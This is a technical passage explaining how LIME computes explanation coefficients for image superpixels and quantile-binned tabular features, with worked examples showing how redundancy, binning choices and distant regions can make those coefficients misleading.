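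Suppose the head is split into four pieces, any one of which is enough to keep the output at 0.7. When a given piece is off, the other three are also off in only one sample out of eight, so the output still averages 0.625. Each piece therefore gets the difference, 0.075, and the four together get 0.3, which is half of the head's actual effect.

The table includes more cases. Its last two columns give the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph, which should be 0.7, and the R² of the fit.

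| Pieces | Model needs | Coefficient of each | Total | Surrogate's prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the head | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | either one | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 2 | both | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 4 | any one | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 4 | any two | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 4 | any three | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 4 | all four | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

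LIME gives a piece the same coefficient, 0.075, whether the model needs all four pieces or any one of them is enough. But hiding one piece in the original photograph would lower the output by 0.6 in the first case and change nothing in the second.

Adding up the coefficients of neighbouring superpixels doesn't recover the effect of the whole object, because the total is no more reliable than the individual coefficients. If a head is split across several superpixels, the total can be half of the head's effect or one and a half times as large, depending on how much of the head the model needs for its prediction.

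Redundancy is especially misleading when the segmentation is fine. Image classifiers can often recognise an animal from an ear, an eye or the muzzle alone, and small superpixels put these parts into separate components. Each part then looks unimportant because the others can usually replace it. If the dog also wears a collar that adds 0.1 to the output by itself and fits into one superpixel, the collar will rank above each of the four pieces of the head. A reader would conclude that the model relies mainly on the collar, although the head as a whole has six times the effect.

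If the head is split into ten pieces, any one of which is enough, each coefficient falls to about 0.001. Only one sample in 1,024 hides all ten pieces, so a run with 1,000 samples includes, on average, about one image without the head. The random error in each coefficient is then as large as the coefficient. This may partly explain why Rashid and colleagues found that the explanation of their hyena photograph faded as they increased the number of superpixels.

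The software returns two numbers that can serve as warning signs. One is R², which falls from 1 to 0.27 in the example when four redundant pieces replace the whole head. The other is the surrogate's prediction for the original image, called local_pred in the *lime package* documentation. A prediction well above the model's output suggests that parts of the image can replace one another, and one well below it suggests that the model's output depends on several parts being present together. These signs are rough because a real image contains many such effects at once.

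A more direct check is to hide the highest-ranked superpixels in the original image, first one at a time and then together. If hiding each one alone changes the model's output little but hiding them all changes it a lot, they are redundant. This takes only a few extra runs of the model. Merging neighbouring superpixels and running LIME again also helps, because redundancy within a component doesn't reduce its coefficient.

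### The connection to integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, another explanation method, changes the image gradually from a reference image to the original, averages how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. Garreau and Mardaoui noticed that this has the same form as their result for linear models, with the average sensitivity in place of λ. If the reference image is the fill and the model is smooth enough, adding up the integrated gradients within each superpixel should roughly reproduce LIME's coefficients.

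They tested this on seven neural networks with 1,000 images each, comparing the five superpixels that each method ranked highest. For a simple network with one hidden layer, which classified small photographs with 35% accuracy, the lists were almost identical, with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.99. The coefficient was 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same kind of photographs, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks on ordinary photographs, which means about three of the five superpixels were shared. Random lists would have a coefficient of 0.05.

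The decline fits the dog example. Integrated gradients fades the whole image in and out at once, whereas LIME hides some parts completely and leaves others untouched. The two agree when the parts contribute separately, and larger networks probably rely more on combinations of parts. Even where the lists overlapped, the coefficients were quite different. For models whose output changes in steps, there is no connection between the two methods. A random forest's output doesn't change with tiny changes in a pixel, so its integrated gradients are zero everywhere, but LIME can still explain it.

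For smooth models, the approximation takes much less computation, with 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 model runs. However, it needs access to the model's gradients, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not test whether the resulting explanations are good.

### Are random patterns of holes a fair test?

LIME switches each superpixel on or off independently, although neighbouring parts of an object normally appear together. Its samples therefore have scattered holes that real photographs don't. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, argue that such samples give the surrogate misleading information.

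MPS-LIME builds its samples from groups of adjacent superpixels. It treats the superpixels as points in a network and links those that touch. Each single superpixel, each linked pair and each set of three that are all linked to one another becomes one sample. MPS-LIME does not choose the groups at random, so repeated runs on the same superpixels use the same samples. It also uses fewer samples, at most about 400 for 60 superpixels.

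Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on six photographs classified by Google's Inception network. MPS-LIME took about half as long as ordinary LIME on average, and its R² was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.35 to 0.74 for LIME. LIME's surrogate also predicted impossible probabilities for four of the six original photographs, such as 1.63 for a chameleon to which the network had given 0.99. Such overestimates can occur when a model needs only some of an object's parts, as in the dog example.

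Each method's surrogate was scored on its own samples, so the R² values don't show that MPS-LIME explains the network better. A linear model may fit a few hundred similar images more easily than a thousand varied ones.

The new samples are not obviously more natural either. According to the paper, each one shows only the superpixels in its group, so at least 57 of the 60 are hidden. Coefficients from such samples measure what a superpixel adds to an almost empty image. If the model needs all four pieces of the dog's head, every piece gets a coefficient of zero, because no group contains more than three superpixels. Yet MPS-LIME's surrogate predicted the output for all six original images to within 0.016, which would be surprising if it had been fitted only to nearly empty images. Perhaps the original image dominated the fit, or the code hid the groups instead of showing them.

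When LIME switches superpixels on and off independently, the others are equally likely to be on whether a given superpixel is on or off. The difference in the model's average output between those two cases therefore isolates that superpixel's average contribution. If two neighbours were usually on or off together, LIME would have fewer samples for telling which of them matters.

Tan and colleagues criticise the same samples for being too far from the original. The average distance they measured was about 0.7 times the length of the original image's vector of pixel values. That is close to √0.5, the relative distance produced by painting half of an evenly bright image black. One of their alternatives draws samples from a bell-shaped distribution around the original, without any fill. The coefficients then describe how the model's output changes with small changes in the image, which is useful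 but doesn't show what would happen if an object were absent.

A simpler adjustment is to keep each superpixel with a probability q greater than one half. If either of two pieces of the dog's head is enough, each gets a coefficient of 0.6 × (1 − q), and if the model needs both, each gets 0.6 × q. These are equal at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.7 they are 0.18 and 0.42. The closer q is to 1, the closer each coefficient is to the effect of hiding that piece alone. Redundant pieces become even harder to find, but the user can tell them apart from necessary ones.

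### Checking the fit before reading the coefficients

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson used LIME with this setting and checked the surrogate's fit first. They trained networks to predict how authentic people would find an AI-generated image, to see whether explanations of the networks could reveal what the people had looked at. They used 1,367 images that 25 people had rated, and added a small trainable part to each of six existing image networks.

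For each image, Re Depaolini and Hasson ran LIME with up to 150 SLIC superpixels and 1,200 samples. They kept each superpixel with a probability of 0.7 and filled the removed ones with the image's average colour. The average R² was 0.56 and 0.60 for the two VGG networks but only about 0.43 for ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3. They called these fits moderate and advised caution in interpreting the coefficients.

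Even these values are somewhat inflated, because a surrogate with so many coefficients also fits some random variation. In the dog example, an R² of 0.67 was already low enough for the same coefficients to describe two opposite kinds of behaviour.

The coefficients were nevertheless quite stable within each type of network. When Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten versions of each, the maps of coefficients for the same image had an average correlation of 0.76 to 0.88 within a type. Agreement between types was generally low, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. A stable map from one type of network is therefore weak evidence about what people look at.

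The networks with the best fit weren't the most informative either, because R² doesn't measure whether the network itself has learned the right thing. The VGG networks had the highest R², but they had mostly learned to predict image quality, which correlates with perceived authenticity. Once the researchers accounted for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no remaining connection to the authenticity ratings.

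Re Depaolini and Hasson also combined all 60 trained networks, and the combination predicted the ratings better than any single network. LIME's surrogate fitted the combination fairly well, with an R² of 0.6 to 0.7. But LIME's maps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by covering small squares of the image one at a time. Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that LIME was not a viable substitute for the covering method, which is much slower.

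The disagreement could arise even if LIME worked correctly. Covering one square of an otherwise complete image measures the effect of removing that square alone, whereas LIME averages over images in which about 30% of the superpixels are missing. If several areas of an image can replace one another, covering any one of them changes the model's output little, but LIME still gives each some credit.

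## How numerical features become quantile bins and then ones and zeros

LIME needs components that can be on or off. A table's columns, such as age and income, don't work as they are, because every loan applicant has some age. Tabular LIME therefore turns each column into a statement that is true of the row being explained, such as "age is between 37 and 48". A perturbed sample gets a 1 if the statement is also true of it and a 0 if it isn't.

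Such statements also put all columns on the same scale, because each effect is measured as the effect of a statement being true. With raw numbers, the effect of one more year of age is hard to compare with the effect of one more euro of income. The contributors' guide in LIME's repository calls binning "definitely more interpretable" than using the raw numbers, but lists finding better alternatives as an open task.

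### The default procedure

LIME does the first two steps below once, when the user sets it up with training data, and repeats the others for every row it explains.

1. For each numerical column, find the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data. These three edges divide the column into four quartile bins. A value equal to an edge belongs to the lower bin.
2. For each bin, record the share of training rows that fall in it, the mean and standard deviation of their values, and the lowest and highest values that the bin allows. The outer bins end at the smallest and largest values in the training data.
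3. Find the bin that contains the explained row's value in each column.
4. For each perturbed sample, draw a bin for every column. The draws for different columns are independent.
5. Draw a value inside each chosen bin from a truncated normal distribution. This is a bell curve with the bin's own mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's limits.
6. Write a 1 for each column where the drawn bin is the explained row's bin, and a 0 for every other column.
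7. Run the black-box model on the drawn values, and give each sample a proximity weight based on its number of zeros.
8. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the model's outputs from the ones and zeros.

The first sample is an exception to steps 4 and 5 because it is always the explained row itself. Its entries are all ones and its weight is 1.

With m zeros among d columns, the Euclidean distance is √m and the default bandwidth is 0.75√d, so the proximity weight is

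π = exp(−m / (1.125 d)).

Step 8 produces one coefficient per column, not one per bin. The surrogate model has a term for "age is between 37 and 48" but none for the other three age ranges, which all count as 0. If the user asks for six or fewer components, LIME adds columns to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the fit most. For larger numbers, including the default of ten, it fits all the columns, keeps those whose coefficients are largest in absolute value, and fits again.

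LIME computes the bin edges and the other statistics from the training data, which is why a tabular explainer, unlike a text explainer, needs a training set, as a LIME tutorial on nbviewer explains. Steps 1 to 6 don't use the black-box model. Two people explaining the same prediction of the same model can therefore get different components if one gives LIME last year's applicants and the other gives it this year's.

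### A worked example

Suppose a lender has training data on eight applicants. Their ages are 22, 28, 32, 36, 38, 46, 54 and 62, and their incomes, in thousands of euros, are 18, 20, 24, 28, 32, 38, 46 and 70. Each list is sorted, so the first age and the first income need not belong to the same person.

The 25th percentile of the ages lies three quarters of the way from the second value to the third, which is 28 + 0.75 × 4 = 31. The median is 37, halfway between 36 and 38, and the 75th percentile is 46 + 0.25 × 8 = 48. The same calculation for income gives edges of 23, 30 and 40. Each bin holds two of the eight applicants.

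| Column | Bin | Limits for drawn values | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 31 or less | 22 to 31 | 25 | 3 |
| Age | over 31, up to 37 | 31 to 37 | 34 | 2 |
| Age | over 37, up to 48 | 37 to 48 | 42 | 4 |
| Age | over 48 | 48 to 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Income | 23 or less | 18 to 23 | 19 | 1 |
| Income | over 23, up to 30 | 23 to 30 | 26 | 2 |
| Income | over 30, up to 40 | 30 to 40 | 35 | 3 |
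| Income | over 40 | 40 to 70 | 58 | 12 |

The explained row describes an applicant aged 41 with an income of 27. The two interpretable components are therefore "age is over 37 and up to 48" and "income is over 23 and up to 30".

LIME normally uses 5,000 samples, but four are enough to show the steps. The first is the applicant. For the second, suppose LIME draws the third age bin and the top income bin, and then an age of 44.6 and an income of 55.2. The age is 3.6 years above the applicant's but in the same bin, so it gets a 1. The income is in a different bin, so it gets a 0.

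With two columns, the weight is exp(−m / 2.25), which is 0.64 for one zero and 0.41 for two.

| Sample | Age | Income | Age component | Income component | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the applicant) | 41 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 55.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 24.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 33.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

The black-box model receives the second and third columns of this table. The surrogate model receives only the fourth and fifth, along with the weights and the black-box model's outputs.

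Sample 4 has the lowest weight even though its values are fairly close to the applicant's. The weight depends only on whether the bins match, so ages of 36.9 and 22 count as equally far from the applicant's age.

### What the code does differently from the theory

Garreau and von Luxburg's mathematical analysis of tabular LIME describes a version that draws every bin of a column with equal probability. The LIME software instead draws each bin with a probability equal to its share of the training data, as the source code reproduced in Hugging Face's *lime tabular* shows. For quartile bins, the two rules usually give almost the same result, because each bin holds about a quarter of the rows.

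The software's sampling differs from sampling bins with equal probabilities when a column has many repeated values. For example, if 90% of the training rows have zero capital gains, all three percentiles for that column are zero, and LIME merges them into a single edge. This leaves two bins, "0 or less" with 90% of the rows and "over 0" with 10%. For an applicant without capital gains, the component is on in about 90% of the software's samples but would be on in only 50% under equal probabilities.

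The software's bandwidth of 0.75√d is also narrower than the √(0.75d) that Garreau and von Luxburg give. With the theory's wider bandwidth, the weights of 0.64 and 0.41 in the worked example would become 0.72 and 0.51. Neither difference affects the theory's general argument, but anyone who compares its predictions with the software's output has to allow for both.

Part of the documentation can also mislead. *lime package* says that the tabular explainer draws numerical values from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole column, but this applies only when the user switches binning off. The setting sample_around_instance, which centres the draws on the explained row, also works only with binning off. A user who turns it on with the default bins to get a more local explanation will see no effect and no warning.

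Repeated values also trigger a bug in the code that turns bins back into numbers. If at least a quarter or so of the training rows share a column's lowest value, the first bin begins and ends at that value. The code should then return the value itself, but it returns the value's distance from the bin's mean, which is zero. This does no harm for capital gains, where the lowest value is already zero. But if the column is household size and 30% of applicants live alone, LIME gives the black-box model a household of zero people whenever it draws the bin "1 or less". A model that divides income by household size would then divide by zero, though a decision tree that separates households at 1.5 people would treat 0 and 1 alike.

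The labels can be confusing for columns with small values, because LIME rounds the bin edges to two decimal places. A bin for concentrations between 0.001 and 0.004 appears as "0.00 < concentration <= 0.00". Converting the column to a smaller unit before giving the data to LIME solves this.

### Categorical columns

Columns such as occupation or type of housing already have discrete values, so LIME doesn't bin them. For each sample, it draws a category with probability equal to that category's share of the training rows, then writes a 1 if it matches the explained row's category and a 0 otherwise. If the explained row has rented housing, the component is "housing = rented", and if 40% of the training rows also have rented housing, the component is 1 in about 40% of the samples.

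When a category is rare, few of LIME's samples contain it. If one applicant in 200 is a beekeeper, the component "occupation = beekeeper" is 1 in only about 25 of 5,000 samples, so its coefficient depends heavily on which other values those samples happen to have.

When a categorical component is on, the feature keeps its exact value, as a word or superpixel does. If the feature has only two categories, its value is also known when the component is off. If it has more than two, LIME again has to draw one of several alternatives.

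The user has to specify which columns are categorical, and LIME treats all the others as continuous. Categories are often stored as numbers, so a categorical column can easily look continuous. If occupations have codes from 0 to 14 and the user forgets to list the column, LIME will produce components such as "3 < occupation <= 7", which group unrelated jobs together. It will also give the model invalid occupation codes such as 5.38.

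This problem is milder for genuine counts. LIME does not round the values it draws, so a column for the number of children can contain 1.37. Many models accept such values, but their training data contained none.

### How switching off a bin differs from hiding part of an image

Because LIME draws numerical values at random, two samples with the same ones and zeros can get different outputs from the black-box model. A surrogate that uses only the ones and zeros cannot account for that difference.

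If the training values are spread evenly across a bin, a value at the centre is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one at either edge, so the samples are more concentrated around the centre than the data. If a bin contains two separate groups, drawing from a bell curve produces values between them. This happens in the iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The tests in LIME's repository list its quartile bins, and the second bin for petal length runs from 1.60 to 4.35 cm. It contains six flowers with petals of 1.7 or 1.9 cm and 25 with petals of 3.0 to 4.3 cm. The bin's mean is 3.47 cm and its standard deviation is 0.89 cm, so about 32% of the values drawn from it fall between 1.9 and 3.0 cm, where the dataset has no flowers.

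The meaning of "off" differs even more. A superpixel that is off has been painted over, while an income that is off is an income in a different bin, which may be higher or lower. This avoids one difficulty with images, since the model never receives anything like a grey patch and every drawn number normally lies within the range of the training data. But a 0 can stand for quite different situations. In the worked example, the income component is 0 for an applicant who earns 19,000 and for one who earns 58,000.

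This limits how well the surrogate can fit even a very simple model. Suppose the lender's model depends only on income, and its score rises by the same amount for each additional euro. With the bins and weights from the worked example, the surrogate's R² would be only about 0.13, however many samples LIME drew. For an image, a linear black-box model gives an R² of 1, as long as the superpixels and the fill stay fixed. A low R² for a table can therefore result from representing three different ranges by the same zero, even when the black-box model is simple.

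The explained row also has much less influence on the samples than an explained image does. Superpixels come from the image that LIME is explaining, so each new image gets its own components, but the bin edges stay the same for every row in the table. This makes explanations easier to compare, because "income is over 23, up to 30" means the same thing for every applicant. But it also means that, apart from the first sample, the rows that LIME gives to the model don't depend on the explained row. The explained row only determines which entries become ones and hence how much each sample counts.

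With quartile bins, each column matches the explained row in about a quarter of the samples. The average sample therefore has three quarters of its components off, compared with half for an image, and its weight is about 0.5. Few samples fall in the explained row's box, the region where every feature lies in the same bin as that row. Four bins per column give 4ᵈ boxes for d columns, or about a million for ten columns, so a run with 5,000 samples will usually contain only one row from that box, the explained row itself.

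### Deciles, entropy and the settings in R

The Python software offers two built-in alternatives to quartiles. The decile option divides each column into ten bins with about a tenth of the training rows each. The entropy option trains a small decision tree for each column to predict the training labels from that column alone, then uses the tree's thresholds as bin edges. The tree has at most three levels of splits, so a column gets at most eight bins. If the tree finds no useful threshold, LIME divides the column at its median.

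The table shows the bin edges for petal length from the repository's tests, and the smallest and largest shares of the 150 flowers in any bin.

| Option | Edges (cm) | Bins | Share of flowers per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile | 1.60, 4.35, 5.10 | 4 | 21% to 29% |
| Decile | 1.40, 1.50, 1.70, 3.90, 4.35, 4.64, 5.00, 5.32, 5.80 | 10 | 7% to 16% |
| Entropy | 2.45, 4.45, 4.75, 5.15 | 5 | 11% to 33% |

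Entropy-based binning places its first edge at 2.45 cm, in the middle of the gap that the quartile bin covers. This edge separates every *Iris setosa* from the other two species. The quartile edges can't do this, because they depend only on how many flowers lie on each side.

Entropy bins are useful when the classes change at clear thresholds, but they are based on the labels in the training data, not the black-box model's predictions. If the model has learned a different threshold, perhaps a wrong one, the bin edges may miss it. Entropy bins also hold very unequal shares of the data, so sampling them by frequency differs noticeably from sampling them with equal probability.

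Deciles keep a value closer to the original than quartiles do when the component is on, but each component is on in only about 10% of the samples. If the variation that the surrogate can't explain stays the same, the random error in a coefficient is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of samples with the component on. Decile coefficients are therefore about 1.4 times as uncertain as quartile coefficients, so LIME would need roughly twice as many samples to make up for it.

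Users can also set their own bin edges by writing a small custom discretiser. A lender whose rules change at ages 18 and 65 could use those ages as edges, which would be easier to interpret than 31, 37 and 48.

The R version of LIME also uses four quantile bins and 5,000 samples by default. Users can change the number of bins or choose bins of equal width, according to the package manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025). For the incomes in the worked example, equal-width bins would have edges at 31, 44 and 57. Four of the eight applicants would be in the lowest bin and only one in each of the top two.

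When a column has so many repeated values that its quantiles leave fewer than two bins, the R package switches to bins of equal width and warns the user (*R/a_dataframe.R*). The same model and data would therefore produce components with different meanings in R and Python. In the capital gains column, the R package would put small gains in the same bin as zero, whereas the Python package would separate zero from everything above it.

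R also calculates its default weights differently, as 1 minus the Gower distance, with no bandwidth. The Gower distance divides the difference in each numerical column by the column's range and averages the results over all columns. R calculates it from the actual values, not from the ones and zeros. For the four samples above, with ranges of 40 years and 52,000 euros, the weights are as follows.

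| Sample | Components on | Python's weight | R's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the applicant) | both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | age | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | income | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 4 | neither | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Sample 4 has the lowest weight in Python but the highest of the three altered samples in R, because both of its values lie just outside the applicant's bins. R's weights better match the ordinary meaning of "nearby". However, the surrogate still receives only ones and zeros, so in R sample 4 strongly influences the effect LIME estimates for "off" in both columns.

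### Drawing each column separately

All these versions bin one column at a time. Default LIME also samples each column independently, so it ignores any correlation between them. In the iris data, long petals are also wide. No flower has a petal more than 5.10 cm long and at most 0.30 cm wide, yet about 6% of LIME's samples have this combination. If two columns rise and fall together perfectly, real rows occupy only 4 of the 16 combinations of their quartile bins. LIME spreads its samples over all 16, so three quarters of them are rows that could never occur.

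In this way, a lender's model might receive a 25-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. The model did not learn how to score such people from its training data, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. LIME still uses those outputs to calculate the coefficients supposed to explain a real applicant's score.

As with superpixels, independent draws help show which of two related columns the model uses, but only by testing the model on unrealistic rows. How much that matters depends on the model. A model that adds up a separate effect for each column will behave the same on impossible rows as on real ones, but a model with many interactions may not. The contributors' guide in LIME's repository lists better sampling for tables as another open task and suggests "some form of conditional sampling", in which the values drawn for one column would depend on those already drawn for others.

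Users can prevent some impossible rows in how they prepare the data. Many models represent occupation as yes-or-no columns, one for each job. If LIME receives these columns separately, it will create applicants with three occupations or none. Giving LIME a single categorical column and converting it to the yes-or-no format inside the function that calls the model is safer. The same approach works for columns calculated from others, such as a ratio of debt to income. If the function calculates the ratio after LIME has drawn the debt and the income, the three numbers will be consistent.

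## What the number attached to a quantile bin measures

A tabular explanation for the lender's applicant who earns 27,000 euros might contain the line "income is over 23 and up to 30: −11". Whether the income lowered the score by 11 points depends on which other incomes LIME compared it with. Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the coefficients that makes this comparison explicit.

### The theorem for tables

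As with images, the theorem gives the values that the coefficients settle on as the number of samples grows. It makes four assumptions:

- The black-box model's output stays within fixed limits over the region where LIME draws its samples.
- Every feature has p bins. LIME draws each bin with probability 1/p, independently for each feature.
- The proximity weight is exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features that are off.
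- The surrogate comes from weighted least squares on all d features, with no penalty on large coefficients.

The limit coefficient of feature j is then

βⱼ = ((pc)² E[π zⱼ f(x)] − pc E[π f(x)]) / ((pc − 1) C),

where E is the average over LIME's random draws. The constant c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) exp(−1/(2ν²)) is the average factor that one feature contributes to the weight, and C = cᵈ is the average weight of a sample.

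If the bandwidth is very large, all weights approach 1, and so do c and C. Since feature j is on in a share 1/p of the samples, E[zⱼ f(x)] equals E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] / p. The formula becomes

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(x)]).

This is the average prediction in the matching bin minus the overall average, multiplied by 4/3 for quartile bins. The overall average is itself a mixture, with a share 1/p of "on" samples and (p − 1)/p of "off" samples. The matching bin's average therefore differs from it by only (p − 1)/p of the gap between on and off. The factor p/(p − 1) restores the full gap, so

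βⱼ = E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(x) | zⱼ = 0].

A superpixel's coefficient has the same form when the bandwidth is large. For tables, the on-minus-off reading is exact at every bandwidth, provided that both averages use the proximity weights. Each feature that is off multiplies the weight by the same factor, exp(−1/(2ν²)). Weighting the samples therefore has the same effect as drawing each matching bin more often, with probability

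α = 1 / (1 + (p − 1) exp(−1/(2ν²)))

instead of 1/p. The features stay independent of one another, and least squares on independent binary variables gives each variable the difference between its two averages.

The software samples each bin in proportion to its share of the training data, which isn't always 1/p. The number can still be read as the "on" average minus the "off" average, but when the shares differ, the "off" average gives more weight to bins with more training data.

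### Ignored features and linear models

If the model doesn't use a feature, its average output is the same whether that feature is on or off, so the feature's limit coefficient is zero. This holds even if the unused feature is strongly correlated with one that the model does use, because LIME draws the columns separately.

In a real run, a feature the model ignores still gets a small coefficient by chance. With quartile bins and 5,000 samples of roughly equal weight, the coefficient's random error is about s/31, where s is the standard deviation of the outputs around the surrogate's predictions. If s is 0.2, a coefficient of 0.005 is indistinguishable from zero.

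*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows why this comparison is worth making. Patel trained a random forest on census data, rounded people's ages to a few representative values before passing them to the forest, and measured how much LIME's coefficient for age changed. In four of six settings, it changed no more than it did when LIME was rerun on the unaltered data with a new random seed. Patel turned off LIME's own binning, so the size of the noise doesn't apply to quantile bins, but the same check works for them.

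For a linear model f(x) = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_d x_d, the other features cancel out of the difference, which leaves

βⱼ = λⱼ × (mean value of feature j in the matching bin − its mean value in the other bins).

LIME's coefficient for each feature is therefore proportional to the model's weight on that feature, so if the model's weight on income doubles, LIME's coefficient for income doubles too. The bandwidth doesn't affect the coefficients because it doesn't change either mean.

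Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had already found this proportionality in a simpler version of tabular LIME. That version draws values from a normal distribution and bases the weights on the actual distance from the explained row, not on the number of matching bins. They tested it on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight other features that f does not use. Over 20 runs of 10,000 samples each, the coefficients of the unused features stayed close to zero.

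The coefficients of the two relevant features were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. The factor of proportionality depends on where the explained row's value lies, so it differs between features. Ranking features by their LIME coefficients therefore does not rank them by the model's sensitivity, even for a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against attaching much importance to the sizes of the coefficients.

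### A feature that matters but gets zero

The factor in brackets can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg illustrate this with the one-feature model f(x) = λx and data spread evenly between −10 and 10.

With four bins, the edges are −5, 0 and 5. The value x = 1 lies in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The overall mean is 0, so the coefficient is 4/3 × 2.5λ = 3.33λ. With five bins, the same value lies in the bin from −2 to 2, whose mean is 0, so the coefficient is 0.

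The table gives the limit coefficients for several values.

| Explained value | 4 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −3.33λ | 0 | −1.11λ |
| 0.1 | 3.33λ | 0 | 1.11λ |
| 1 | 3.33λ | 0 | 1.11λ |
| 3 | 3.33λ | 5λ | 3.33λ |
| 9 | 10λ | 10λ | 10λ |

A user who sees the zero would conclude that the model ignores x, although x is the only feature it uses. Collecting more samples would only bring the estimate closer to zero.

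With four bins, the values 0.1 and −0.1 get opposite coefficients even though the model's outputs for them are almost the same. The negative coefficient means only that values in its bin give lower outputs, on average, than values in the other bins. If λ is positive, a higher x would still raise the output, though a user might read the negative coefficient to mean that it would lower the output.

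Cancellation can also happen with an even number of bins and skewed data. The lender's eight training incomes have a long upper tail, as incomes usually do. Suppose the score rises by one point per thousand euros of income and depends on nothing else. With the default quartile bins, the coefficients are as follows.

| Applicant's income (thousand euros) | Limit coefficient |
|---|---|
| 23 or less | −20 |
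| over 23, up to 30 | −11 |
| over 30, up to 40 | 1 |
| over 40 | 29 |

For an applicant who earns 38,000 euros, the income bin would get a coefficient of about 1, because the high incomes in the top bin nearly balance the low ones in the bottom two. If the score also depended slightly on age, age could easily rank first in this applicant's explanation.

Using more bins doesn't remove the problem. As the bins become narrower, the coefficient for a linear model approaches λⱼ times the difference between the explained value and the feature's average, so it still depends on how unusual the value is. An income close to the average gets a coefficient near zero. This reasonably indicates that the income barely moved the score away from the average, but it doesn't show whether the model uses income. A user can check that by changing only the income in the explained row and running the model again,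 or by explaining a few applicants from other bins.

*Explaining the Explainer* describes a related failure caused by the bandwidth. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 in their test with f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the second feature's coefficient disappeared while the first remained. The version of LIME they tested gives more weight to samples closer to the explained row, so changing the bandwidth moves the centre of the weighted samples. When that centre is at the middle of the explained value's bin, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero. The Python software's default weights treat all values in a bin the same, so the bandwidth cannot remove a linear model's coefficient in this way. The R package calculates its weights from the actual values and is more prone to this failure.

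### One explanation for every row in a box

The limit formula depends on the explained row only through the bins its values fall in. All rows in the same box therefore have the same limit coefficients, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. Two actual runs will differ a little because of random sampling and because LIME includes the explained row as its first sample.

This can make an explanation wrong for some of the people it covers. Suppose the lender's model rejects every applicant over 45 and accepts everyone else, outputting 1 for rejection. It accepts a 41-year-old and rejects a 47-year-old, even though both are in the bin "over 37, up to 48".

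About 19% of the ages that LIME draws from this bin are over 45. The two lower bins contain no one over 45, and everyone in the top bin is over 45, so the average rejection rate outside the bin is 33%. The coefficient is 0.19 − 0.33 = −0.14 for both applicants. The 47-year-old, rejected solely because of age, would get an explanation in which age counts against rejection.

The surrogate also predicts 0.19 for both applicants, though the model outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other. For a linear model, the surrogate predicts the output for a row in which each feature equals the mean of its bin. This differs from the model's actual output by the sum of λⱼ(ξⱼ − bin mean), however many samples LIME draws. In the example of f(x) = λx with four bins, the surrogate predicts 2.5λ for both x = 0.1 and x = 4.9. *Explaining the Explainer* reports a similar result for its simpler version of LIME, in which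 the error at the explained row generally doesn't shrink to zero either.

Two rows with nearly equal values can get different explanations if a bin edge falls between them, even though rows at opposite ends of a bin share one. Suppose a linear model gives the same weight, λ, to two features spread evenly between −10 and 10. A row with the values 4.9 and 5.1 gets coefficients of 3.33λ and 10λ. Someone who read these as importances would conclude that the second feature matters three times as much as the first. Slightly different training data would shift the edges and could cause the same jump for a single applicant.

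### Influence from distant regions

LIME's samples cover the full range of every column, so a coefficient can reflect the model's behaviour far from the explained row. Garreau and von Luxburg show that this produces misleading explanations when the distant region includes the row's value for one feature.

Suppose the lender's model gives a risk score of 1 to applicants aged over 37 and up to 48 who earn 23,000 euros or less, and 0 to everyone else. The applicant whose prediction is being explained is 41 and earns 60,000 euros. The model's output is 0 for this applicant and everywhere else in the applicant's box, and it would remain 0 at any other age.

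With quartile bins and equal weights, the output averages 0.25 when age is on, because a quarter of those samples have an income in the lowest bin. It averages 0 when age is off. LIME therefore gives age a coefficient of 0.25, and a user would conclude that the applicant's age raises the risk score. Income gets −0.08, which is smaller in magnitude, although the high income keeps the score at 0.

If the risky region is instead in the applicant's own box, the model gives a score of 1 to people of this age who earn over 40,000 euros. Age now matters for this applicant, but its coefficient is still 0.25. In a table with twelve columns, LIME's default weights barely separate the two cases, with coefficients of 0.245 for the distant region and 0.264 for the nearby one.

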